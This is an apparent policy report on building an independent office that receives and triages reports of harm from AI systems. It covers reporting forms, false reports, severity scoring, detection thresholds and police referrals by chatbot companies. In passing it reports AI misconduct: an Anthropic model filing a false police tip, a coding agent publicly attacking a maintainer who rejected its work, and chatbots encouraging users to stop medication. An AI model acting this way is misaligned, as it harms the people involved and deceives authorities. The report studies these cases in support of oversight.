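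Some evidence for compulsory reporting comes from hospitals in New York State. A compulsory state system recorded 11,028 harmful events between 1998 and 2003, while a voluntary national system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. Part of that gap is probably because the voluntary system was for deaths and other grave outcomes, while the state system appears to have counted milder ones as well. A weakness of compulsory reporting is that legislators must decide in advance what to include. Reports from the public can reveal harms that nobody had thought to include.

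Proposals differ on how wide the list of reportable problems should be. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) also favours compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, but recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms because broad criteria have sometimes made useful reports hard to find. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) accepts every kind of flaw, including those that have not yet hurt anyone. Bommasani worked on both papers, and the positions are compatible if the law requires companies to report a short list of incidents while the public can report anything.

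An independent office would still miss most complaints if it waited for people to find it. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. Brooks also wrote to the provider, OpenAI. Companies should therefore have to forward complaints of serious harm from their support desks to the independent office, and show customers how to contact it directly.

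### What to ask

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, a free, open-source reporting form, after comparing 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts. The existing forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Developers wanted details such as the exact model version, while the people reporting wanted to finish quickly.

The form deals with this by classifying the report early. It opens with three yes-or-no questions:

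1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

Anyone who answers yes to the third question leaves the form and gets directions to the proper authorities, because even sending such images as evidence can be a crime. The other answers determine which questions follow, so a person reporting an accident doesn't have to answer questions about attackers. Only six of as many as 30 fields are required. At the end, the person can download the report or send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once.

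Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. They tested early versions with security researchers, who asked for more "unknown" options. Affected people would need these even more. Brooks, for example, could hardly have known which version of a model he was talking to. FLARE-AI also keeps no copy of a report by default. This protects privacy, but the software alone cannot be used to follow up with companies or publish counts of reports. It would work best as the front end of an office that does both.

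The form for affected people should begin with an open question about what happened. According to *ASRS Database Online*, NASA takes the reporter's account first, and expert analysts then add the codes that make it searchable. With a form like this, Wood could have left the classification to somebody else. Classifying reports takes skilled staff, and reporting systems can be expensive. Bommasani and colleagues mention an estimate in the billions of dollars for running the new American system of mandatory cyber incident reports for ten years. A language model could do the first sort cheaply, as long as a person reads every report it marks for rejection.

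### Replies, records and protection

A receipt lets people prove that their report exists, which the parents of the nine-year-old girl may not have been able to do. The evidence that replies encourage people to report is mostly testimony. NASA considers feedback to reporters crucial, and Alice valued her call from the police. An office could adopt the seven-day limit that the EU's AI Act sets for regulators as the deadline for its first reply to an individual. It could also discourage hasty closures by letting people reopen cases and by publishing how often they do.

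A reply is of little use if the evidence is gone. Accident investigators can rely on flight recorders, and Dixon and Frase suggest that AI systems might have something similar to record technical data about the model at the time of an incident. But Wei and Heim warn that companies afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. An independent office would therefore need the legal power to order companies to preserve their records.

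A copyright case shows that courts can order AI companies to preserve chat records, but also that such orders can be too broad. In May 2025, a federal court hearing The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. An order covering only one person's account for a few months would avoid most of that problem, and it could give someone like Brooks the kind of protection The New York Times obtained through its lawyers.

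Confidentiality usually suits affected people better than anonymity, because staff can contact them again. Some people will only report anonymously, and the office should accept their reports but explain that it may not be able to investigate. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports. For chatbot users, the more likely threat is losing their account, possibly along with the conversations that prove their case, so the law should forbid companies from closing accounts in retaliation.

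People reporting AI harm should not have to work out which agency is responsible. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a single contact point for reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and its staff pass each report to the right agency. American cybersecurity developed without such a centre, and Wei and Heim count 22 federal agencies with a total of at least 45 reporting requirements.

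Published counts let people check whether others are reporting problems too. NASA announced that ASRS had received 8,846 reports in February 2026, including 1,302 from flight attendants, and had issued 36 alerts. With monthly figures like these for Horizon, a subpostmaster could have checked the helpline's claim that no one else was having problems. But *ASRS* cautions that voluntary reports are not a representative sample. An AI office should print that caution next to every table and publish how many reports it investigated, how many it confirmed and why it closed the rest.

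### One report from start to finish

An invented case, similar to the Utah mother's complaint to the FTC, shows how these features would work together. Ruth's brother Sam has stopped taking his medication for bipolar disorder and says a chatbot helped him see that he didn't need it. Ruth has never used the chatbot, but she has two screenshots.

She follows a link from the company's help page to the independent office and writes down what happened. The form then asks whether anybody has been hurt or is in danger, whether someone may have used the chatbot to harm Sam deliberately, and whether the report involves sexual images of children. She answers "yes", "I don't know" and "no". Because of her first answer, the form immediately shows her a crisis line number, and a staff member rings her that afternoon. She gets a receipt number and a date for the next reply.

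The office orders the company to preserve the conversations on Sam's account. Nobody outside the company may read them yet, because they belong to Sam and he has not complained. If he agrees, investigators can read them. If he refuses, investigators can still ask the same version of the chatbot similar questions and count how often it advises people to stop their medication.

An analyst files the report under "medical advice" and "possible delusional beliefs", marks both as alleged, and finds four other reports from the past month about the same version. Together the five reports justify a test, though one alone might have waited in a queue. The office sends the case to the consumer protection agency, which must return it if it considers the case outside its responsibility. The office also sends a summary without names to the public incident databases.

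After a week Ruth learns that the company has kept the records and that other people have described something similar. A month later Sam agrees to let investigators read the conversations. The company points out that he had told the chatbot he was writing a novel. Investigators run 50 test conversations that don't mention a novel, and in three of them the chatbot encourages the user to stop taking medication.

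The office tells Ruth in writing that it has confirmed a fault but cannot establish that the fault caused Sam's decision. She can reopen the case if she finds more evidence. The company must say what it will change. The next monthly figures show five linked reports and one confirmed fault. The analyst's time and the tests account for most of the cost, and the receipt and letters cost very little.

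### False, coordinated and machine-written reports

An open channel will also attract reports that are mistaken, malicious or invented by software. Curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, has had this problem. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about a fifth of that year's security reports to the project looked like AI-generated rubbish. Only about 5% of all the reports described a real vulnerability. Curl stopped paying for valid reports at the end of January 2026.

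A channel for affected people does not need to pay anyone, which removes one motive for false reports. But a competitor may still want to damage a product, or a plaintiff may want more evidence for a lawsuit. An AI agent may also file a false report unprompted, as an Anthropic model did when it sent a false tip to Philadelphia police. The office could ask whether a person works for a rival or is suing the company, but it should not reject reports on that ground, because that would exclude people like Brooks, who is now suing OpenAI.

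Filtering reports with software that claims to detect machine-written text is dangerous because it can reject many honest reports. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 reports are fakes, and that the detector flags 90% of the fakes and 10% of the honest reports. It flags 180 fakes and 80 honest reports, so nearly a third of the flagged reports are honest. The real share could be higher because many honest people use a chatbot to help them write, especially in a second language. When the software flags a report, a member of staff should follow up with a question, and the system should never delete the report automatically.

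Checking a report against the company's records makes a false report easier to detect, because a stranger cannot easily put an invented conversation in the logs. But some people have deleted their accounts, and a rejected job applicant may never have had one. The company could also deny that a record exists, so an investigator should be able to inspect the system. A missing record is a reason to ask for other evidence before deciding that the report is false.

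Requiring official identification would stop many fakes, but it would also stop people who have no papers or fear that the company will learn their names. X's nudity form had this drawback. A telephone call is less of an obstacle, and the office could offer letters or a trusted intermediary, such as a victims' charity, to people who cannot safely take one.

Calls can also help staff handle a flood of similar reports. If 500 nearly identical reports arrive in a day, staff could treat them as one allegation and call 30 randomly chosen senders. If only a tenth of the 500 were genuine and those senders answered, staff would have about a 96% chance of reaching at least one of them. Staff should not assume that a coordinated complaint is false, because victims' groups tell their members where to report and what to include. The subpostmasters who beat the Post Office in court had also organised.

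## How to sort AI incident reports by urgency

Even honest reports can arrive faster than staff can investigate them, so a reporting office has to triage them, or decide which to open first. A report can wait a month and still be investigated properly, so triage need not amount to dismissal. But if newer reports keep ranking above an older one, nobody ever opens it, and the person who sent it is no better off than a stalking victim whom the police sent home.

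Scores can hide the judgment that a harm doesn't count. Suppose an office rates every report on deaths, injuries and financial loss. Allan Brooks would probably have scored zero on all three while he believed that the world's infrastructure was in danger. An official who told him that nothing had really happened would have had to defend that opinion, but may not have to defend a zero because it looks like a measurement.

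Missing information can also lower a score. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* describes how a language model rates each entry in the AI Incident Database on 13 kinds of harm, with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Entries that don't mention a kind of harm are rated negligible for it, so that rating may only mean that no journalist asked about it. The developers report that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is good enough for finding patterns across many entries, but an office handling one person's complaint should mark missing information as "unknown" and ask for it.

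### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested whether a set of triage rules would catch serious AI incidents. They based the rules on AI laws and on practice in public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety. An assessor applies eight criteria in order:

1. **Cause.** Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. **Scope.** Does a legal exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
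3. **Immediate escalation.** Did AI help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? Any of these is enough, even if nobody has been hurt.
4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor treats them as a group.
5. **Harm.** What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
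6. **Spread.** Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. **Irreversibility.** Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrow escape reveal a fault that other systems may share?

Sorting an incident has three possible results. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means countries should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. A discarded incident may still be a matter for the local police.

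| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of Grok made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-assisted influence campaigns | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network of more than 280 websites planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |
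| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

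The rules worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was obvious. The espionage case, for example, met the test for immediate escalation. But Gomez and colleagues wrote and applied the rules themselves, and they accept that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. They also included no clearly minor complaints, so the exercise cannot show how often the rules would raise false alarms.

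They identify four patterns in current laws that lead officials to miss incidents.

| Pattern | What officials can miss | How another field handles it |
|---|---|---|
| The law waits for confirmed harm | A model helps someone with a weapon, and the developer never learns what happened next | Countries must tell the World Health Organization about any case of smallpox |
| Officials assess each incident alone | Thousands of similar images, none severe by itself | EU financial firms must combine related computer failures that have the same root cause |
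| Nobody can apply the threshold in practice | "Serious harm" to health, for which a developer has no measure | EU financial rules use figures, such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption |
| The law expects a single event | Emotional dependence that develops across a large population | Banks compare fraud losses with a normal level |

Exact thresholds can also be too high. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a security breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. The breach would fall below California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, although the harm is easy to describe.

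### Adding up smaller harms

The results for the Grok images and the psychological harm are hard to reconcile with the scale's rules. Both cases escalated only because the assessors grouped many small harms together. One image might rate level 2 or 3, but users were making about 6,700 an hour at the peak, and Gomez and colleagues put the total at level 4 or 5. Yet they also report that neither case reached level 4 in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both reached level 3 in several categories, and the scale had no rule for combining those ratings.

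The assessors therefore seem to have used their own judgement to fill a gap in the written rules. They were probably right, since governments treated both harms as serious. But less sympathetic staff could follow the same rules and discard both cases, so an office needs a written rule for adding up harm.

To add up harm across people, staff can group reports that share a cause and fall within a set period, as EU financial firms do. Adding across categories is harder because the categories overlap. An office might count level 3 in three categories as level 4, but a woman's distress over a faked picture could then count three times, as psychological harm, a loss of dignity and a breach of her rights. Staff would have to check that the three ratings were for different injuries.

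*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) observes that many reporting systems have no deliberate step for combining reports, and that these systems seem to have had little effect beyond the reports themselves. For example, a bank's complaints department can refund each customer without noticing that one program made all the errors.

The same output can also harm one person more than another. A chatbot that agrees with a grandiose idea may amuse most people and endanger someone with psychosis. Gomez and colleagues suggest raising the severity rating when the affected people are vulnerable. They point out that developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but do not use this information to rate incidents.

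This adjustment should only raise a rating. If staff could also lower one because the person seemed resilient, they might repeat the mistake of the English officers who worried less about a woman when her stalker was a former boyfriend. Brooks had no history of mental illness, so checking his medical history would have given no warning. An office also shouldn't require people to disclose a diagnosis before it takes them seriously.

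How long a report can wait depends partly on whether the harm can be reversed. Gomez and colleagues divide irreversibility into four questions: whether anyone can contain the harm, regain control of the system, restore the system's technical state and return society to how it was. If a faked nude picture spreads, a company can block further copies and repair its image generator, but it cannot make the victim's colleagues forget what they saw. A report about a picture that only three people have seen may therefore be more urgent than one about a picture that has been online for a year, even though the older picture has done more damage.

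### Harm that never stops

Grouping reports works poorly for a standing condition, which is harm that continues across many people with no single start or end. Millions of people talk to chatbots every day, and at any time some of them are becoming more deluded or dependent. An office would be in a permanent state of emergency if it escalated whenever such harm existed, but it would never act if it waited for a distinct event.

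Gomez and colleagues propose adopting a practice from finance, where banks expect some fraud and investigate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Suppose a chatbot company checks 100,000 randomly chosen conversations a week and usually finds 70 with signs of delusion. Chance alone would typically move that number by about eight in either direction. A week with 75 would mean little, but a week with 110 would justify investigating what had changed.

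This method has a serious weakness, because it treats whatever was happening when monitoring began as normal. If 70 was already too many, the company could continue at 70 forever without setting off an alarm. A gradual rise may also escape notice if the company keeps updating its baseline. At 2% a week, the number would double in about eight months. The office should therefore keep the original baseline for comparison and also set an absolute ceiling.

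Companies would first have to count the same thing. OpenAI has published estimates of possible psychosis and mania, while Anthropic has studied "disempowerment", roughly the risk that a chatbot will distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic's researchers found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations, and the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Nobody can tell from these figures which company's chatbot is more dangerous. Even Gomez and colleagues describe OpenAI's 0.07% figure as including suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI counted separately.

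Mengesha and colleagues describe the trend, once figures exist, by separating exposure (how many people or conversations could be affected) from the rate of harm. If both are rising, the problem is "escalating" and needs urgent attention. If exposure is rising but the rate is falling, it is "mitigating". If exposure is falling but the rate is rising, it is "concentrating". If neither is rising, it is "receding".

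The label "mitigating" could mislead a busy official. It would fit the estimates for chatbots and suicide, in which the share of bad conversations fell in 2025 but the number rose. An official who saw only the label might move staff elsewhere, so the total number of bad conversations should appear next to it.

### How likely a report must be to deserve a check

Staff also have to decide what to do about a report they doubt. Let *p* be the probability that it is true. If they investigate and it is false, they waste an amount *C*_fp, the cost of a false alarm. If they ignore it and it is true, the harm continues at a cost *C*_fn, the cost of a missed harm. On average, ignoring the report costs *p* × *C*_fn, and investigating it wastes (1 − *p*) × *C*_fp. They should investigate when

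*p* × *C*_fn > (1 − *p*) × *C*_fp

Rearranging this gives a threshold, *p*\*, above which a check is worthwhile:

*p*\* = *C*_fp / (*C*_fp + *C*_fn)

If missing a real harm is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a report is worth investigating when the chance that it's true is above 1/51, or about 2%. An official who thinks a report is 95% likely to be false should still look into it. If missing the harm is only 4 times as bad, the threshold rises to 20%. Thinking a report is probably false is therefore a poor reason to ignore it when the reported harm is serious, though it may be a good reason when the complaint is minor.

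Someone has to decide how many afternoons wasted on false alarms are worth one prevented psychotic episode. That is a value judgement, and it can't be derived from a formula. Officials make it whether or not they write it down, but if they published the ratio, other people could at least dispute it.

A shortage of staff raises the threshold. Suppose that an office receives 1,000 reports a month, with the same costs of 1 and 50.

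| Number of reports | Chance that each is true | True reports expected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 30 |
| 300 | 5% | 15 |
| 600 | 1% | 6 |

The reports in the first two rows exceed the 2% threshold, so the office should investigate all 400. If it has staff for only 150, it can investigate the 100 reports most likely to be true and 50 from the next group. That leaves 250 uninvestigated, about 12 of which are true. The staff shortage has in effect raised the office's threshold from 2% to 5%.

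The formula can account for this by adding the value of whatever the staff must give up. Suppose they would otherwise check a report with a 5% chance of being true, which is worth 0.05 × 50 − 0.95 × 1, or 1.55. Another report must be worth at least that much to take its place, so the threshold becomes (1 + 1.55)/51, or 5%.

The office should record those 250 reports as "not investigated for lack of staff" rather than "not serious enough". Michael Lipsky noticed that overworked officials come to see their shortcuts as good judgement. Counting these reports separately would make that harder and show legislators what the office could do with a larger budget.

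### Twelve reports of delusions

Related reports can move a doubtful case above the threshold. Suppose that 12 of 200 reports about one chatbot mention delusions, compared with 20 of 2,000 about all other chatbots. The shares are 6% and 1%, a ratio of 6, which is well above the ratio that usually prompts a closer look. If the true share for this chatbot were also 1%, the chance of 12 or more such reports in 200 would be about one in a million, so the difference is almost certainly not due to luck.

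The high ratio could still be due to publicity. Suppose the office had 190 reports about this chatbot, two of which mentioned delusions, close to the normal share. A newspaper then publishes a story about a man whom the chatbot had convinced he was a prophet. Ten readers recognise what happened to them and report it. Delusions now appear in 12 of 200 reports, a ratio of 6, although the chatbot is no more dangerous than its rivals.

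All ten of those people may be telling the truth. The article has changed who reports, as news coverage did with Toyota's cars, and it may have revealed a harm that users of every chatbot experience but don't report. Staff can ask each person when the problem began and whether they had read about similar cases, and can test this chatbot and its rivals with the same conversations. The test is better evidence because newspaper coverage cannot affect its results.

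Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out how much unequal reporting can weaken such a finding. Their method looks for groups of people whom a system harms more than others. It compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who used the system. If the group's share of reports is at least *β* times its share of users, and its members file at most *b* times as many reports per case of harm as the average, then

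the group's risk ÷ the average risk ≥ *β* / *b*

In their example, a group is overrepresented by a factor of 1.75, and its members are at most 1.25 times as likely as the average user to report a harm. They therefore suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average user. The same reasoning applies roughly to the chatbot. If publicity could have made its users six times as likely to report delusions, the ratio of 6 is no evidence of extra risk. If publicity could at most have doubled their reporting, the risk is still at least three times as high.

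An analyst who runs an ordinary statistical test after every new report will eventually get an alarming result by chance, and one who tests hundreds of groups will get several. Dai and colleagues designed their tests to allow for both problems. On real data about vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, they found groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that earlier researchers had needed.

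The method requires knowing who uses the system, and only the company knows that for a chatbot. It also requires a believable value for *b*, which reports alone cannot provide. An office could estimate *b* by asking people in a survey whether they suffered the harm and whether they told anyone.

### Triage in practice

The largest test of triage for online harm is the CyberTipline, the American system for reporting the sexual exploitation of children. Federal law requires companies to report abuse images they find. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit, receives the reports and passes them to police. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* summarises a 2024 study based on interviews with 66 people at companies, police forces and charities.

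Police had too many reports, but they had even more trouble telling which ones mattered. Two reports might each describe a man who had uploaded one old picture, with nothing to show that one could lead nowhere and the other to a child he was currently abusing. *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) illustrates this with an imagined detective's morning. The detective spends 30 minutes on a video before realising that a colleague elsewhere already has the suspect's case, and another 15 closing three reports about a well-known joke image.

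A better formula would not have helped this detective much, because it would give similar reports similar scores. More information would help. For example, NCMEC could check whether the uploader's internet address had appeared on file-sharing networks known for abuse images, and it could link more reports about the same person. Companies could also tick the form's box for joke images.

Companies have little reason to take such care. In a New Mexico trial in March 2026, state officials called many of Meta's tips "trash", and Meta's head of child safety policy blamed the federal reporting law (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). A company that fails to report may break the law, but the police bear nearly all the burden of a useless report. In the threshold formula, the company's *C*_fp is therefore close to zero, and so is its threshold.

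NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists 21.3 million reports, of which staff marked about 53,000, or one in 400, as urgent. More than 10% of the reports from companies lacked enough information to work out where the offence took place. For each of 12 companies, including Character.AI's owner and xAI, more than half the reports lacked this information, though xAI's reports improved in early 2026. AI companies are also adding to the volume. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline in the first six months of 2026.

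Even so, an estimated 5% to 7.6% of American reports lead to an arrest, according to the Stanford study quoted by Techdirt. An arrest is not the same as rescuing a child, but the figure suggests that the average report would clear a 2% threshold. It would be a mistake to ignore all the reports because most lead nowhere.

The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) found that CyberTipline reports had grown steadily over a decade, largely because social media had gained more accounts. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025, after a new law required companies to report it. Both increases create work for the police, but neither shows that the average child faces more risk.

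Two legal problems could also affect an AI reporting office. Until Congress extended the period to a year in 2024, American companies had to keep reported material for only 90 days, so it had often disappeared by the time police asked for it. A federal court also treats NCMEC as part of the government, so if NCMEC tells companies what to look for, courts may throw out the evidence. An American office that told chatbot companies which private conversations to search could face the same problem.

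Checklists can fail too. Police in much of Britain use one called DASH to assess domestic abuse and stalking. They ask the victim a series of questions, then grade the risk as standard, medium or high. *Dashing Hopes?* (Turner, Medina and Brown, 2019) compared these grades with later police records and found that they predicted further abuse poorly. This may be partly because officers protect the victims they grade as high risk, which can prevent the predicted abuse. Later records also miss any abuse that victims no longer report. A checklist that predicts poorly may still prompt officers to ask about violence, but they may also treat a "standard" grade as proof that the victim is safe.

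### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

AI companies do their own triage when they decide whether to tell the police about a user. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, injured about 25 and then killed herself in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada, according to police cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June. Staff reviewed it and banned her, but did not contact the police. The case is number 1375 in the AI Incident Database.

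O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff had not found "credible and imminent planning". Requiring planning to be "imminent" sets a high bar, because a user could describe a believable wish to kill people without meeting it if they didn't mention a date. Police applied much the same rule in the 1990s when they told stalking victims to come back once the stalker had threatened them in person.

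The ban also made her harder to monitor. She had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. Staff could have kept the case open after the ban and watched for her return, whether or not they called the police.

OpenAI has since loosened its test, which no longer requires a user to mention a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the June account. But she wrote this within weeks of the shooting, when it would have been very hard to say anything else, and she did not estimate how many harmless users would also meet the new test.

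That number could be large because mass killers are rare. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot and ten of them are planning an attack. Software that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000 will flag about 10,000 innocent people. If human reviewers then clear 99% of those people and none of the nine attackers, the police will still receive the names of about 100 innocent people along with the nine attackers.

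If a missed attack is 2,000 times as bad as a wrongful referral, the threshold formula implies that the company should refer anyone with at least a 0.05% chance of attacking, and so should send all 10,000 names to the police without review. The police could not investigate that many, just as detectives cannot keep up with the CyberTipline. The formula also adds up harms that fall on different people. If armed officers visit an innocent person at night, the policy's average benefit to others does not compensate that person. People who fear a referral may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including those whom it might have persuaded to get help.

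The known referrals have had both possible outcomes. In one case, OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old Florida man who had described to ChatGPT plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). Police went to check on the woman, who had saved screenshots of his threats and harassment. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 to charges that included aggravated stalking, and got eight years' probation. OpenAI's report got police to visit a stalking victim, which many victims in the 1990s could not do by asking for help themselves.

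A Brazilian farmer's case is less clear. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes how police held the farmer for 54 days over conversations with ChatGPT about killing his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and complains that OpenAI passed on only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida police also received only the user's messages. The replies might show that a user was writing fiction, or that the chatbot had encouraged him, so investigators should get the whole conversation.

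Anthropic, too, refers users to the police. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that a Florida woman was facing a felony charge in October 2026 after she told Claude about violent ideas. The charge doesn't establish that she was dangerous.

Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no outcomes for its 200 referrals and no earlier figure for comparison. The company has promised a safety report in early 2027 but has not committed to including either. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore tell whether its new threshold is too low or still too high. To find out, an independent reviewer would need to know what happened to the people OpenAI referred and examine a sample of those it flagged but did not refer.

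A company can reduce the conflict between safety and privacy by setting a different threshold for each action. A second look by a trained reviewer does the user little harm, so even a small chance of violence should justify it. A call to the police can do the user serious harm and should require much stronger evidence, though not a specific date for the planned violence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes similar stages, with automated flags followed by human review and then a deeper investigation of a few cases. The June account reached human review, so the fault was probably in the final test rather than in the number of stages.

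Gomez and colleagues' rules discarded this case at the outset because the AI had not helped cause the shooting. That is reasonable for rules about harm done by AI. But an office that used only those rules could not record that a company had received a warning and not passed it on.

### A triage procedure

An office could combine these methods in seven steps, each meant to prevent a particular failure.

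1. **Read every report for immediate danger on the day it arrives.** Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's e-mail about the Medicare breach. A person should make this check, and doubts about the evidence should not delay it.
2. **Mark missing facts as unknown.** A blank must not count as zero, because the people who know least about a system are often those it has harmed.
3. **Look for related reports before scoring.** The Post Office judged each subpostmaster's complaint separately and so missed what they had in common.
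4. **Score severity, number of people, vulnerability and irreversibility separately, and rank by the highest score.** An average can hide a disaster. One score of 5 and three scores of 1 average only 2.
5. **Compare the chance that the report is true with a published threshold for that kind of harm.** Staff should use a higher threshold for calling the police than for making a check, and should record when only a lack of staff prevented an investigation.
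6. **Track standing conditions against a fixed baseline and a ceiling.** Otherwise a harm that affects thousands of people every week may never produce a report that ranks high enough to investigate.
7. **Investigate a random sample of the low-ranked reports.** The investigators should not know how a report ranked, so that a low score doesn't influence what they find.

Random review matters because an office otherwise learns only about the reports it chose to investigate. If its ranking consistently puts true complaints about delusions at the bottom, staff will never see the evidence that the ranking is wrong. They will also become more confident in it, since the reports they do investigate often turn out to be true.

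The sample can be small. The office with staff for 150 investigations a month could reserve 15 for random review and have 150 results in ten months. If none of those reports proved true, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the low-ranked reports were true. In the earlier example the real share is slightly above 2%, so the office would probably find about three true reports and learn that its cut-off was too high. It would give up 15 investigations a month of reports with a 5% chance of being true, but because random review would also find some true reports, the total found would fall by less than half a report a month on average.
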